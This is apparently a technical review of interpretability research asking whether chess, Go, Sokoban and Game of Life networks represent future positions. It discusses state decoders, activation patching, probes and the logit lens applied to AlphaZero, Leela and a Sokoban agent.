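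The even spacing also fits a simpler description. A recurrent layer that has almost learned the one-generation rule makes a few mistakes at each step, and these spread to neighbouring cells at the next step. The second grid is therefore more accurate than the third, and the third more accurate than the fourth, until the layer has learned the rule almost perfectly. In both descriptions, the network computes the generations one after another.

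### A network that only counts live cells

The post describes a harder version of the experiment, in which the network had to predict the number of live cells in the final grid instead of the grid itself. This version used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that learns what to keep in memory and what to discard at each step. A separate counting network turned the LSTM's last hidden state into a number.

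The network no longer has to output a grid, so it is less obvious that it will represent one. The decoder also has a harder job. It learned to rebuild the first grid from the encoder's output, and adversarial training taught it to make the other hidden states look like real grids, but it never learned to produce the final grid. The researchers could therefore include the final grid in their test as well as the intermediate ones. They measured the correlation between decoded and true grids:

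| Generations | LSTM steps | Runs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.86 |

A correlation of 0 means that the decoded grid gives no information about which cells are alive, and 1 means that it matches perfectly. To compare these results with the earlier ones, suppose that a share *p* of the cells is alive in both the decoded and the true grid. With a correlation of *r*, the two grids agree in a share

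$$1 - 2p(1-p)(1-r)$$

of cells. If *p* is 27%, a correlation of 0.73 corresponds to about 89% of cells and 0.93 to about 97%. The 95% threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, and only one of the seven averages is above it. The decoded grids are clearly related to the true ones, but most of them would probably not have counted as matches in the paper. (The comparison is rough, because later generations have different shares of live cells and the decoded cells may not have been exactly 0 or 1.)

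Surprisingly, the highest correlation came from networks with fewer steps than generations. The post does not explain how it pairs decoded grids with true ones when the numbers differ, and a network with only two hidden states might have had fewer chances to be wrong. In an example with a correlation of 0.87, two consecutive hidden states decoded to the second grid, and the next decoded to something like the final grid. The network seems to have waited for a step, which is one of the possibilities the researchers had expected.

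Wichers and colleagues again encouraged the same format at both ends, by also training the counting network to count the live cells in the first grid from the encoder's output. This makes the results weaker evidence about networks without such training. But counting alone would not make a grid decodable, because the number of live cells doesn't depend on their positions. The counting network could have worked equally well with a format that put the cells in a different order, and the decoder would then have shown the wrong grid. The decoder often put live cells in the right places, which suggests that the LSTM kept more of the encoder's format than the counting network needed.

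### How well an uninformed guess would do

Neither text reports how well a decoder would score if the hidden states contained nothing useful. For the paper's main test, it is possible to estimate this. Suppose that each cell of the first grid is alive with a probability of one half. The eight neighbours of a cell can be alive or dead in 256 equally likely combinations, of which 28 have exactly two live cells and 56 have exactly three. A dead cell comes alive in 56 of these cases, and a live cell survives in 28 + 56 = 84 of them. The share of live cells in the next generation is therefore

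$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{56}{256} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{84}{256} = \frac{70}{256} \approx 27\%.$$

McCrum and Kee get the same figure and find that simulated grids agree with it. A decoder that always showed an empty grid would match about 73% of cells. One that copied the first grid would match only 55%, and its correlation with the second grid would be about 0.12. Both percentages are far below the 95% threshold, and on a grid of any reasonable size these decoders would almost never pass by luck.

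This estimate depends on how many cells are alive at the start. If one cell in ten is alive, the same calculation gives 4.8% alive in the next generation, so an empty grid would reach the threshold on average. The threshold is even easier to reach on settled grids. Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, found that random grids eventually settle into small patterns that stay still or repeat, with 2.87% of cells alive, so an empty grid would match 97% of cells. Copying the first grid would also work, because a settled grid hardly changes from one generation to the next.

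According to the paper, the starting grids were random, but the researchers sometimes ran the rules beforehand to get more interesting patterns. It does not give the number of generations or the share of cells that were alive. A random grid can take thousands of generations to settle, so a short run would not have made the test trivial.

The paper's low scores are also some evidence that most of its grids were not this easy. Two of the plain decoders averaged only 0.11 and 0.15, but even poor decoders could have scored well if an empty grid had usually been enough. This isn't conclusive, because a poor decoder might show random cells instead. A more direct check would be to report the scores of an empty grid, a copy of the first grid, and a decoder trained in the same way on a network with random weights.

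### Simulation along a single path

Wichers and colleagues only decoded the hidden states, so even a perfect score would not prove that the networks use the intermediate grids. They probably do, because they need some way to reach the right answer and they learn the intermediate grids first. The experiment on chains of links in *Inside the Loop* shows that researchers can directly test whether a network uses its intermediate answers if they know what each of those answers is.

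The Game of Life also avoids most of the difficulties that planning would create for the decoder. Each grid has only one successor, so the network never has to store several candidates at once. It can also discard each grid once it has computed the next, whereas a chess network has to keep the current position.

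## The first test on a chess network

Wichers and colleagues also applied their decoder to a pretrained AlphaZero-style chess network. The decoder mostly produced flawed copies of the current board, and they found no consistent sign of future positions. They report this result in one sentence of their paper and a few paragraphs of their post, without any figures.

### The network and the decoder

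AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Like Leela, it combines a neural network with a search program. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, train the network to minimize

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $v$ is the result the network predicts and $z$ is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). The network gives move $a$ the probability $p_a$, and the search gives it $\pi_a$. The last term penalizes large weights. Nothing in this loss refers to a future board, so training does not directly reward the network for storing one in a readable form.

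The post does not say which AlphaZero network the researchers used or how large it was. DeepMind's own chess network, which McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, has 20 layers. A convolution turns the board into 256 numbers for each square. Residual blocks, which are small groups of layers whose input is added to their output, then update these numbers. The policy head and the value head both take the output of the last block as input.

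Wichers and colleagues left the network's weights unchanged and trained only the decoder, at two places. Let $h_1$ be the output of the first convolutional layer, $h_L$ the output of the last layer before the heads separate, $s$ the current board, and $s_m$ the board after the move $m$ that the network predicts. The decoder learned to produce

$$D(h_1) \approx s \quad \text{and} \quad D(h_L) \approx s_m.$$

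They then applied it to the layers in between, where it had no target.

Unlike the Game of Life networks, the chess network outputs a move instead of a state, and its format was fixed before the decoder's training began.

### What the decoder showed

Without the adversarial loss, the decoded boards often looked like the current position with pieces added or removed, seemingly at random. In one published example, a rook disappears and a queen appears. Some layers decoded to valid queen moves, but not consistently. Adding the adversarial loss made no noticeable difference.

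Wichers and colleagues say that another example "shows the valid queen moves". The plural "moves" may mean that queens appeared on several squares the real queen could reach. If so, the decoded board was not random, but no single move could have produced it.

The adversarial loss probably failed because the discriminator does not receive the current board, and without that comparison a decoded board that lacks a rook looks normal. Giving the discriminator both boards would create a new problem, because the decoder could then learn to draw legal moves whether or not the network had considered them.

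### Why the boards resembled the current position

A decoder would produce near-copies of the current board even if the network were planning. AlphaZero's residual connections copy each block's input into its output, so the current board tends to persist. The hidden layers also have to keep the positions of the pieces until the end, because the policy head has to give legal moves a high probability. McGrath and colleagues followed one number in the hidden state that was high when two opposing pawns faced each other in the centre. It responded to much the same pattern in all 20 layers.

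Other numbers changed meaning between layers. One of them, aligned with e4, at first responded to an opposing bishop in the centre, then in later layers to an opposing pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3 that attacks e4. A decoder that had learned the first meaning would tend to add a bishop when the number was high because of the pawn or the knight. The decoder combines many such numbers, so one misleading number may not matter, but enough of them could produce the seemingly random pieces.

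A similar mistake might explain the rook and the queen. McGrath and colleagues found numbers in the first layer that respond to any piece that moves along ranks and files, whether rook or queen. If later layers changed these numbers, the decoder could confuse the two pieces. This is only a guess, since it is unclear from the post whether the queen appeared on the rook's square.

Research on image classifiers suggests that the format is likely to change most in the first few blocks. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) compared the size of each block's change with the size of the vector the block received. One of the networks tested had ten blocks of equal size, which makes it fairly similar to AlphaZero. Its first few blocks changed the vector by up to twice its original size, while later blocks changed it much less. Removing the first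 block ruined the network's accuracy, but removing most of the later ones had little effect.

If the chess network behaves like this, $h_1$ is a poor layer for training the decoder, because the largest changes come right after it. The outputs of later blocks would resemble each other more than they resemble $h_1$, so a decoder trained only on $h_1$ could make more mistakes in the middle layers than one trained on, say, $h_5$, even when decoding the current board. Training decoders at several depths and testing each on the other layers would show how much of the error comes from this mismatch.

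### Next-move boards in the last layers

Decoding the board after the predicted move from a layer just before $h_L$ would be weak evidence of planning, because the decoder also learned to show that board at $h_L$. The policy head calculates the move from $h_L$, so $h_L$ must contain information about the move, however the network arrived at it. The decoder can combine this information with the current board and draw the result. If the last few blocks change the hidden state little, the decoder will probably draw the same result one or two layers earlier.

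Suppose a network always plays a fork when it recognises the pattern, without computing what happens next. Its last layers still contain the current board and the chosen knight move, so the decoder could combine these to show the knight on its new square, even though the network never represented that future board.

A decoded board would be more informative if it showed a different move from the one the network finally chooses, especially in a middle layer. A board from two or three moves ahead would also be more informative, because the decoder never learned to draw those. But a rejected move could also be a temporary preference. When Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's policy head to its layers in a mate-in-two puzzle, the head already favoured queen moves at the input. No information had passed between squares by then, so this preference can't have come from examining the position.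 The valid queen moves in the decoded boards could have a similar origin.

The second training target may also have been too easy. An ordinary move changes two squares, so a decoder that ignores the move and copies the current board gets 62 of 64 squares right, or 97%. If the loss weights every square equally, learning the move reduces it only slightly. Wichers and colleagues do not report how often the trained decoder drew exactly the right board at $h_L$.

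### What a count would have needed

The post doesn't report what share of decoded boards are one legal move away from the current position, or what share of randomly edited boards are. Comparing the two would have helped readers judge whether the occasional valid queen moves arose by chance.

The baseline can be high for queens. Suppose White has 12 pieces and 30 legal moves, none of them special moves such as castling. Moving a random white piece to any of the other 63 squares gives 12 × 63 = 756 possible boards, of which 30, or about 4%, result from legal moves. If the piece is always a queen with ten legal moves, the share rises to 10 out of 63, or 16%. For a knight with four legal moves, it is 6%. A decoder that misplaced the queen at random would show a legal queen move about one time in six, and checking several layers would raise the odds of finding one.

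These calculations assume that the decoder moves a piece. Only adding or only removing a piece never gives the result of an ordinary move. The random edits should therefore match the decoded boards in their mix of additions, removals and moved pieces, and in the kinds of piece involved.

A second count could test whether the decoded moves are good. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, give rough baselines from 10,000 chess puzzles. A random legal move was the solution 5.5% of the time, and copying the move from the most similar position in their training data was right 18.6% of the time. So decoded moves could be correct well above chance and still come from remembered patterns.

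### Explanations for the negative result

Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that either the network does not search or their technique failed to detect the search. The technique could have missed it for several reasons.

Because the AlphaZero program already searches, the network itself may not. In the training runs that McGrath and colleagues describe, the program ran 800 simulations before each move, and the network only had to predict the outcome, which it could do by recognising patterns. Jenner and colleagues later found look-ahead in Leela, but Leela is a transformer, in which any two squares can exchange information within one layer. AlphaZero's filters connect only neighbouring squares. Each block applies two filters, so information travels at most two squares per block and needs three or four blocks to cross the board. This limits how much the network could search, but a 20-layer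 network could still follow a few long moves in sequence.

The network may also store possible moves in a different format. McGrath and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in AlphaZero's hidden states without specifying in advance what the patterns should mean. Some of the patterns were maps of the current board, and none showed a future position. One map marked squares that pieces could reach diagonally, another counted how many opposing pieces could move to each square, and a third seemed to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

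Such maps would explain the valid queen moves quite well. If a number on f7 means the queen can move there, a decoder trained to find pieces might draw a queen on f7. The explanation is tentative, because McGrath and colleagues selected these examples, could not interpret most patterns in the later layers, and may have studied a different network. They also did not test whether changing the maps changed the network's moves.

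Alternatively, the network may hold several candidate positions at once, and the decoder may show a mixture of them. Razlighi and colleagues observed something like this in an image generator that they trained to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in 20 steps. After the first step, several possible moves appeared as overlapping marks, and later steps settled on one. The strongest marks after the first step gave the right move in 62.5% of puzzles, compared with 56.0% for the finished picture.

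The comparison with a chess network is loose. Razlighi and colleagues trained their model with a squared error, which makes the best guess from pure noise an average of the possible answers. AlphaZero's middle layers are not trained toward such a target. But the way Razlighi and colleagues read the mixture could be useful. They measured the strength of the marks on every square, whereas the boards in the post show one letter per square. A researcher could keep the decoder's scores for every piece on every square and check which ones rise above their values for the current board. This might reveal candidates too weak to appear as letters.

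### Planning in more abstract terms

Wichers and colleagues instead favour the explanation that networks plan in more abstract terms than they use for their input. A person planning a day thinks of making breakfast and driving to work, without imagining every detail they will see. Similarly, a chess network might plan to attack the kingside or develop the queen without specifying where every piece will be, as its input has to.

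They conjectured this after seeing the result. Their decoder can only output boards, so it would fail in much the same way if the network planned abstractly, stored exact moves in another format, or did not plan at all.

McGrath and colleagues provide some independent support for part of the idea. They trained probes to predict concepts such as king safety, threats and mobility from AlphaZero's hidden states. Many concepts were easier to predict from the hidden states than from the input, so the network computes abstract features. But these features describe the current position, and a network can calculate that Black's king is unsafe without planning to attack it. The probes also did not test whether the network uses this information.

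Abstract plans also seem insufficient for tactical positions, where planning would be most valuable. In one of Razlighi and colleagues' puzzles, White should sacrifice a rook to force mate in three. If White also has a bishop on c3, the queen can mate immediately on h8. "Attack the king" describes both solutions, so a player couldn't choose the right move from that plan alone. A network that works out such moves in advance must represent some exact squares, though not necessarily whole boards. The conjecture is more plausible for quiet positions, where many moves serve the same general aim.

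Further experiments could help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No search | Train probes to find moves later in the best line | They do no better than probes on suitable controls, such as an untrained network |
| A different format | Train the same probes | They find future moves where the state decoder does not |
| Mixed candidates | Compare positions that have one reasonable move with positions that have several | Decoded boards are clearer when there is only one |
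| Abstract plans | Train probes to find general features of later positions, such as an attack on the king | They find these features but not exact future moves |

More than one explanation may be true. If the network mixes several candidates and also stores them in a different format, decoded boards might be no clearer in positions with only one reasonable move than in others. A researcher would need to find the format first and then test for mixtures with a decoder that can read it.

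## What other methods find in chess and Go networks

Leela stores information about its future moves on squares of the current board. Jenner and colleagues found this by changing the network's hidden states and by training probes on them. Neither method requires future positions to be in the encoder's format. The 2024 state-decoder test used a different network, so this finding doesn't establish why that test failed. But it gives a fairly detailed account of how a chess network can look ahead, and so far that account includes no future boards.

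### Squares as tokens

Leela is a transformer, like GPT-2, but it processes the 64 squares of a chessboard instead of the tokens of a text. Each of its 15 layers has an attention sublayer, in which squares exchange information, followed by a feed-forward sublayer, which processes each square separately. Each layer has 24 attention heads, for a total of 360. For every pair of squares, a head calculates a weight that determines how much information one square takes from the other, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head.

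The policy head calculates two vectors for each square, one for moves that start there and one for moves that end there. The score of a move is the product of the first vector at its starting square and the second at its target square. So by the last layer, the information that decides a move has to be on those two squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers might store future moves in a similar way. (The value head instead combines all 64 squares into one estimate of the result.)

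The original network also receives the seven previous positions of the game. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to play equally well without them, because they wanted to use altered positions that have no history. If someone trained a state decoder on the original network, a decoded board one move away from the current one might be the previous position rather than the next.

### Patching the squares of future moves

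Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move. In the puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6, Black's capture is the second move and the rook's checkmate on h4 is the third. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network found difficult. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that each puzzle had a single third move to look for.

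Their main method is activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a second board that differed by one pawn or piece. They chose a change that made Leela stop favouring the winning move but hardly affected the small network's output, in order to pick out details that matter for tactics but not for simple rules of thumb. They then ran Leela on the original board, but at one layer they replaced one square's vector with the same square's vector from the altered board. If the winning move became less likely, the replaced vector must have held information the move depended on.

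They measured the effect by the fall in the log odds of the winning move, where the log odds of a probability *p* are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, because the two boards differed only there. In late layers, the target square of the first move mattered most, as expected from the design of the policy head. In the layers between, the target square of the third move became important. At layer 10, patching it reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%.

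The third move's target might matter for a simpler reason, such as being close to the enemy king. To check this, Jenner and colleagues found the most damaging of the 61 other squares in each puzzle. Even those squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%. The third move's target therefore seems unlikely to be just one of several generally important squares.

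Patching the squares of the second move had no comparable effect. The opponent's reply may have been too obvious to need much storage, or removing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look worse.

### How information travels between moves

Information about the rook on h4 can only affect the knight move if it reaches the knight's squares. Jenner and colleagues found that attention head 12 in layer 12 often carries it there. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 weights was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting only this weight to zero reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting all the head's other weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

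Other heads seem to compute what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. In the example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to the rook's starting square. The network should then still be able to represent the rook move, but not the checkmate that follows. Across puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this kind of blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square instead, made little difference.

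The rook heads link squares along ranks and files even from randomly chosen squares, so they don't depend on a rook being there. They could carry information about a future rook in any format that later layers can read. The network's use of the same heads for real and imagined rooks is therefore not clear evidence for the same-format hypothesis.

#### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the target square of the third move. It takes the target square $t_1$ of Leela's first move and gives every square *y* the score

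$$(U h_y)^{\top}(V h_{t_1}),$$

where $h_y$ is the hidden state on square *y*, and *U* and *V* are matrices learned in training. The probe then picks the square with the highest score. This is nearly the calculation that an attention head uses for its weights. A second probe of the same kind finds the starting square.

After layer 12, the first probe identified the right square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe cannot have computed the answer from the position by itself. The 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear line. In other positions, a researcher wouldn't know which move the probe should find.

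All these results were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the first and second moves end on different squares, and the single weight in head 12 mattered much less there. In the other puzzles, the opponent usually captures the piece that has just moved, as in the knight sacrifice, so some of this mechanism may be specific to sacrifices.

Nobody has yet made Leela pursue a different plan by writing one into its hidden states. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with Filan, Jenner said that subtracting the direction found by the probe often harmed the network's play, but so did random changes of similar size. He also said that some puzzles showed no effect in any of the experiments. The evidence for look-ahead therefore rests mostly on changes that make the network less likely to choose the right move, and on how much larger this effect is at particular squares than elsewhere.

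### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's target square had a clear effect in many puzzles. The seventh move seems close to the limit, because a probe found its target square more accurately than a probe on a random network did, but its accuracy was still low.

The size of the effect depended heavily on which moves share a target square, and Cruz labelled the puzzles accordingly. In the group 11223, each of the opponent's two replies lands on the square the player has just moved to, and the player's fifth move goes somewhere new. Patching the fifth move's target had a strong effect in this group but almost none in the group 11233, where the fifth move goes to the square the opponent has just moved to. The third move showed the same pattern one turn earlier.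 Leela seems to have learned a mechanism that it can apply at several points in a line, but only for certain kinds of sequence.

A probe could also decode the opponent's moves, although patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect. Leela may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time does not reveal, or it may not use it.

#### Does Leela compare lines?

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which starts a different line of play and was chosen by Leela about half the time. Damaging the information on the target square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. So Leela's hidden states contain later moves from both lines, and these moves influence its choice.

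This is weaker evidence than it may seem that Leela compares the lines within its layers. The policy head's probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that makes the first move of B less likely makes other moves more likely. Leela could evaluate each line separately and compare them only in the policy head. This would fit another of Cruz's findings, that head 12 in layer 12 appeared to carry information back along each line independently. But a network that scores several lines by their consequences and plays the best one would still be planning, even if it compares them only at the end.

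Jenner described an informal test to Filan that avoids this problem because it used Leela's evaluation of the position instead of its move probabilities. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating sequence, the evaluation stayed high when the researchers interfered with one of them and fell sharply only when they interfered with both. This would be expected if Leela took the better of two options, but the researchers never published the test or tried it on many puzzles.

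Jenner also says they could not tell which of two ways Leela looks ahead. It might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might consider each possible move and see what could follow. Cruz is even more cautious, saying the results can't settle whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

### The logit lens on Leela's policy head

Patching shows which squares matter at a layer, but not which move the network would choose there. Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to find out. The usual version does not work directly on Leela because of where the network normalizes its vectors. In GPT-2, each layer normalizes a copy of the running sum and adds its result to the original. Leela normalizes the sum itself, twice in every layer:

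$$h' = \mathrm{norm}\big(\alpha h + \mathrm{attention}(h)\big), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{norm}\big(\alpha h' + \mathrm{feedforward}(h')\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34. The layers have numbers from 0 to 14, so a vector taken after layer 10 has missed the last eight normalizations, and the policy head has learned to read vectors that have gone through all of them.

To correct for this, Sandmann and colleagues send the vector through the remaining layers but set the output of every later attention and feed-forward sublayer to zero. Only the normalizations are left. Each one replaces *h* with

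$$\gamma \odot \frac{h - \mathrm{mean}(h)}{\mathrm{sd}(h)},$$

where $\gamma$ contains a learned scale for each of the 768 numbers and $\odot$ multiplies them one by one. (They also leave out a constant that each normalization would add. Keeping it changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.) The policy head then reads the result from all 64 squares.

A state decoder for Leela would need to correct for normalization. By layer 8, the encoder's output has been normalized many times, so a position's encoding would look different even if the sublayers had not changed it. A researcher could pass the encodings of known positions through the same normalizations, with the sublayers switched off, and train the decoder on the results.

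#### What each layer would play

Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each layer plays by having its policy play 400 games against every other layer's policy. The table gives some of the resulting ratings, along with the lens's results for one puzzle, in which Black can give up a knight on g3 and then mate with the rook on h6.

| Layer | Rating (Elo) | Preferred move in the puzzle | Probability of the winning knight move |
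|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | Queen to f2 | 7% |
| 4 | 908 | Queen takes b2 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 997 | Knight to g3 | 27% |
| 10 | 1,082 | Queen to g1 | 25% |
| 12 | 1,356 | Rook to h6 | 28% |
| 13 | 1,670 | Knight to g3 | 49% |
| 14 (full network) | 2,268 | Knight to g3 | 88% |

The ratings rise quickly up to layer 5, slowly up to about layer 11, and then sharply. At layer 10 the policy still plays like a weak amateur, even though patching shows that information about the third move already matters there. A likely reason is that this information has not yet reached the squares of the first move. Head 12 moves it to those squares in layer 12, where the ratings also start to climb steeply. But many other things happen in the last layers, so this is a partial explanation at best.

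The rook move at layer 12 loses if played immediately, but it is also the third move of the winning line. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network rates it highly because it attacks along the edge of the board. Alternatively, layer 12 may store information about the future rook move at the h6 square, which the policy head treats as a move to play now. One puzzle isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It would be easy to count how often a middle layer's top-ranked move is the third move of the winning line, compared with other tempting moves.

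#### Comparison with GPT-2

In GPT-2, the final prediction is usually among the top candidates by the middle layers. Leela's middle layers reveal much less about its final output. Sandmann and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare each layer's ranking of the legal moves with the final ranking. Kendall's τ is the share of move pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across 10,000 positions, τ stayed near zero through the middle layers and rose sharply only from about layer 12.

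Leela's probabilities were about as concentrated on a few moves in the middle layers as at the end, but often on different moves. In the median position, they therefore did not approach the final answer smoothly, although they settled early in a small number of positions.

Some of the disagreement could come from the lens misreading the middle layers, as it does in some language models. The steady rise in playing strength suggests that the lens reads them at least partly correctly. A tuned lens would be a poor way to check, because it would tend to remove the differences in question.

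### Solutions that appear and then disappear

In many puzzles, decoding a middle layer gives the winning move, but the full network plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these puzzles, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to find the rest of the winning line after the first move.

In 63.4% of these puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention sublayer, just before the final feed-forward sublayer. This is stronger evidence than finding that any one of the many layers ranks the right move first, which will sometimes happen by luck. There were also signs of look-ahead, as the third move's target square was again unusually important and a probe identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. In many of these cases, then, the network seems to have computed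 the right line but not played it.

Most of the lost solutions were sacrifices, and in about two thirds of the puzzles Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used hand-written formulas from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, which score a position for features such as king safety and threats. If *c* is one of these scores, *s* the current board and $s_m$ the board after move *m*, then

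$$\Delta c = \sum_m p(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

is how much a layer's policy would raise the score on average, where $p(m)$ is the probability it gives to move *m*. Early and middle layers preferred moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then calculated which change to the hidden state would make the network more sensitive to the opponent's threats, and shifted the hidden state at layer 13 in the opposite direction. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 lost solutions. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the modified network solved 519 more and failed 129 that the original had solved.

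The result supports the idea that a preference for safety hides solutions the network has already found, but doesn't fully establish it. The push was large, about half the average length of the hidden state. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the ordinary set that no layer had solved, so the push did more than restore lost solutions. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, and a network with a weaker preference for safety should do better on them even if it had not already found the solutions. Still, pushes in random directions helped far less, so the improvement depended on the direction of the push.

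Leela's training target did not favor these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the lost puzzles, it gave the winning move an average of 93.1% of its visits. Leela may still make the mistakes because such positions are probably rare in training and a preference for safe moves works well in most games.

The lost puzzles would make a very good test for a state decoder, because researchers know a line that the network seems to have considered and rejected. A decoded line need not match the move the network plays, because a correct reading of layer 12 can differ from the output of layer 14.

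### A Go network and a network that imitates people

Leela Zero is a Go program, separate from Leela. Its network uses convolutions and residual blocks, so it is closer than Leela to the standard AlphaZero design. Experiments from 2023 examined how it evaluates ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. The chase fails if the defender already has a stone in the way. Most of the network's evaluation passed through a single channel, one of 256 grids of numbers in each layer. Replacing this channel's values in the first five layers with those from a board with a blocking stone produced about 80% of the change that adding the stone would cause. Other channels recorded the current stones or the best moves. Many kept the same meaning through much or all of the 40-block network, though some changed role partway.

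This is encouraging for decoding the current board from the middle of such a network, but less so for decoding future boards. People read a ladder by imagining one move after another, but Leela Zero's channel reacted almost as soon as information about the blocking stone could reach it. The channel also looked nearly the same when there was no ladder on the board. It therefore seems to record a feature of the current position that is useful for judging ladders, rather than the result of playing a ladder out move by move.

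More recent work suggests that the best layer to decode may depend on the input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, which imitates human players of a chosen rating. Litman removed its attention heads one at a time and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered for a move. When the chosen rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average became 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper for forks, in a network of only eight layers. Puzzles with mate in one, two or three moves showed similar shifts, so deeper processing did not simply mean looking further ahead. The experiments show where the computation happens, but not which future positions, if any, the network represents.

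### Marks on squares and whole boards

In the knight puzzle, the final position has a white rook on h4, a black pawn on g6, and nothing on d4, where the rook came from. The evidence from Leela shows only that the vector on h4 contains information about the coming rook move, and that the choice of the knight move depends on that information. If the network stores a few pieces of information like this, it has no obvious need to store the whole future position.

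If Leela built whole future boards, the starting square d4 should also change, since the rook has left it. Jenner and colleagues and Cruz both found that patching starting squares had little effect. This is only mild evidence against whole boards, because later layers might not need to know that a square has become empty. More importantly, these researchers were looking for moves rather than whole boards. Nobody has shown a complete future board in Leela's hidden states, but the search for one doesn't seem to have been very thorough.

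A weaker version of the same-format hypothesis could still be true. The mark on h4 might use the encoder's format for a rook on that square. To test this, a researcher could train a probe to identify the piece on a square from the encoder's output, then apply it at layer 10 to the target squares of future moves. If the probe detected a rook on h4 more often than on other empty squares that the rook could reach, part of the future position would be in the encoder's format. A decoder that reconstructs whole boards might miss this, or show it as a stray extra piece.

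Wichers and colleagues saw something like stray pieces in 2024. Their decoder may not have been picking up marks like Leela's, because their convolutional network may have learned to choose moves differently and had no such marks. Running the state decoder on Leela would be a useful next step, because a lack of look-ahead could not explain a failure there.

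## How a Sokoban network stores its plans

A network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban stores its plan as directions attached to squares of the current board. It is probably the best-documented example of a network that learned to plan, so it is a good test of the same-format hypothesis. Researchers have read its plans, rewritten them and traced them to individual weights. The plans they found contain the routes that boxes will take, but no representations of the boards along the way.

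### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square on the other side is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. A single careless push can make a level unsolvable, so researchers often use the game to test planning.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design from 2019. Its encoder uses convolutional filters to turn an 8-by-8 board into 32 numbers for each square. Each of three recurrent layers then updates its own 32 numbers per square, using filters that combine information from neighbouring squares. The agent runs these layers three times before every move, and researchers call each run a tick. The layers keep their numbers between ticks and between moves. Like Leela, the network ends in a policy head and a value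 head.

Bush and colleagues trained their agent by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels. The agent lost 0.01 points at every step, and gained 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It had no built-in search, and its training did not require it to predict future boards. After training, it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

### Reading the plan from each square

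Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about every square. The first is the direction in which the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, and the second is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each prediction can be one of the four directions or "never". The researchers got the correct answers by letting the agent play each level to the end, and trained the probes to predict them from the hidden state earlier in the game. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers in the hidden state at the square in question.

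As a baseline, they trained the same kinds of probe on the input board. The table gives F1 scores, which are 1 if a probe finds every case of a direction with no false alarms and 0 if it finds none. Each range covers the scores for the four directions.

| What the probe predicts | What it reads | Middle layer | Input board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | One square | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Box pushes | 3-by-3 block | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |
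| Agent's steps | One square | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Agent's steps | 3-by-3 block | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

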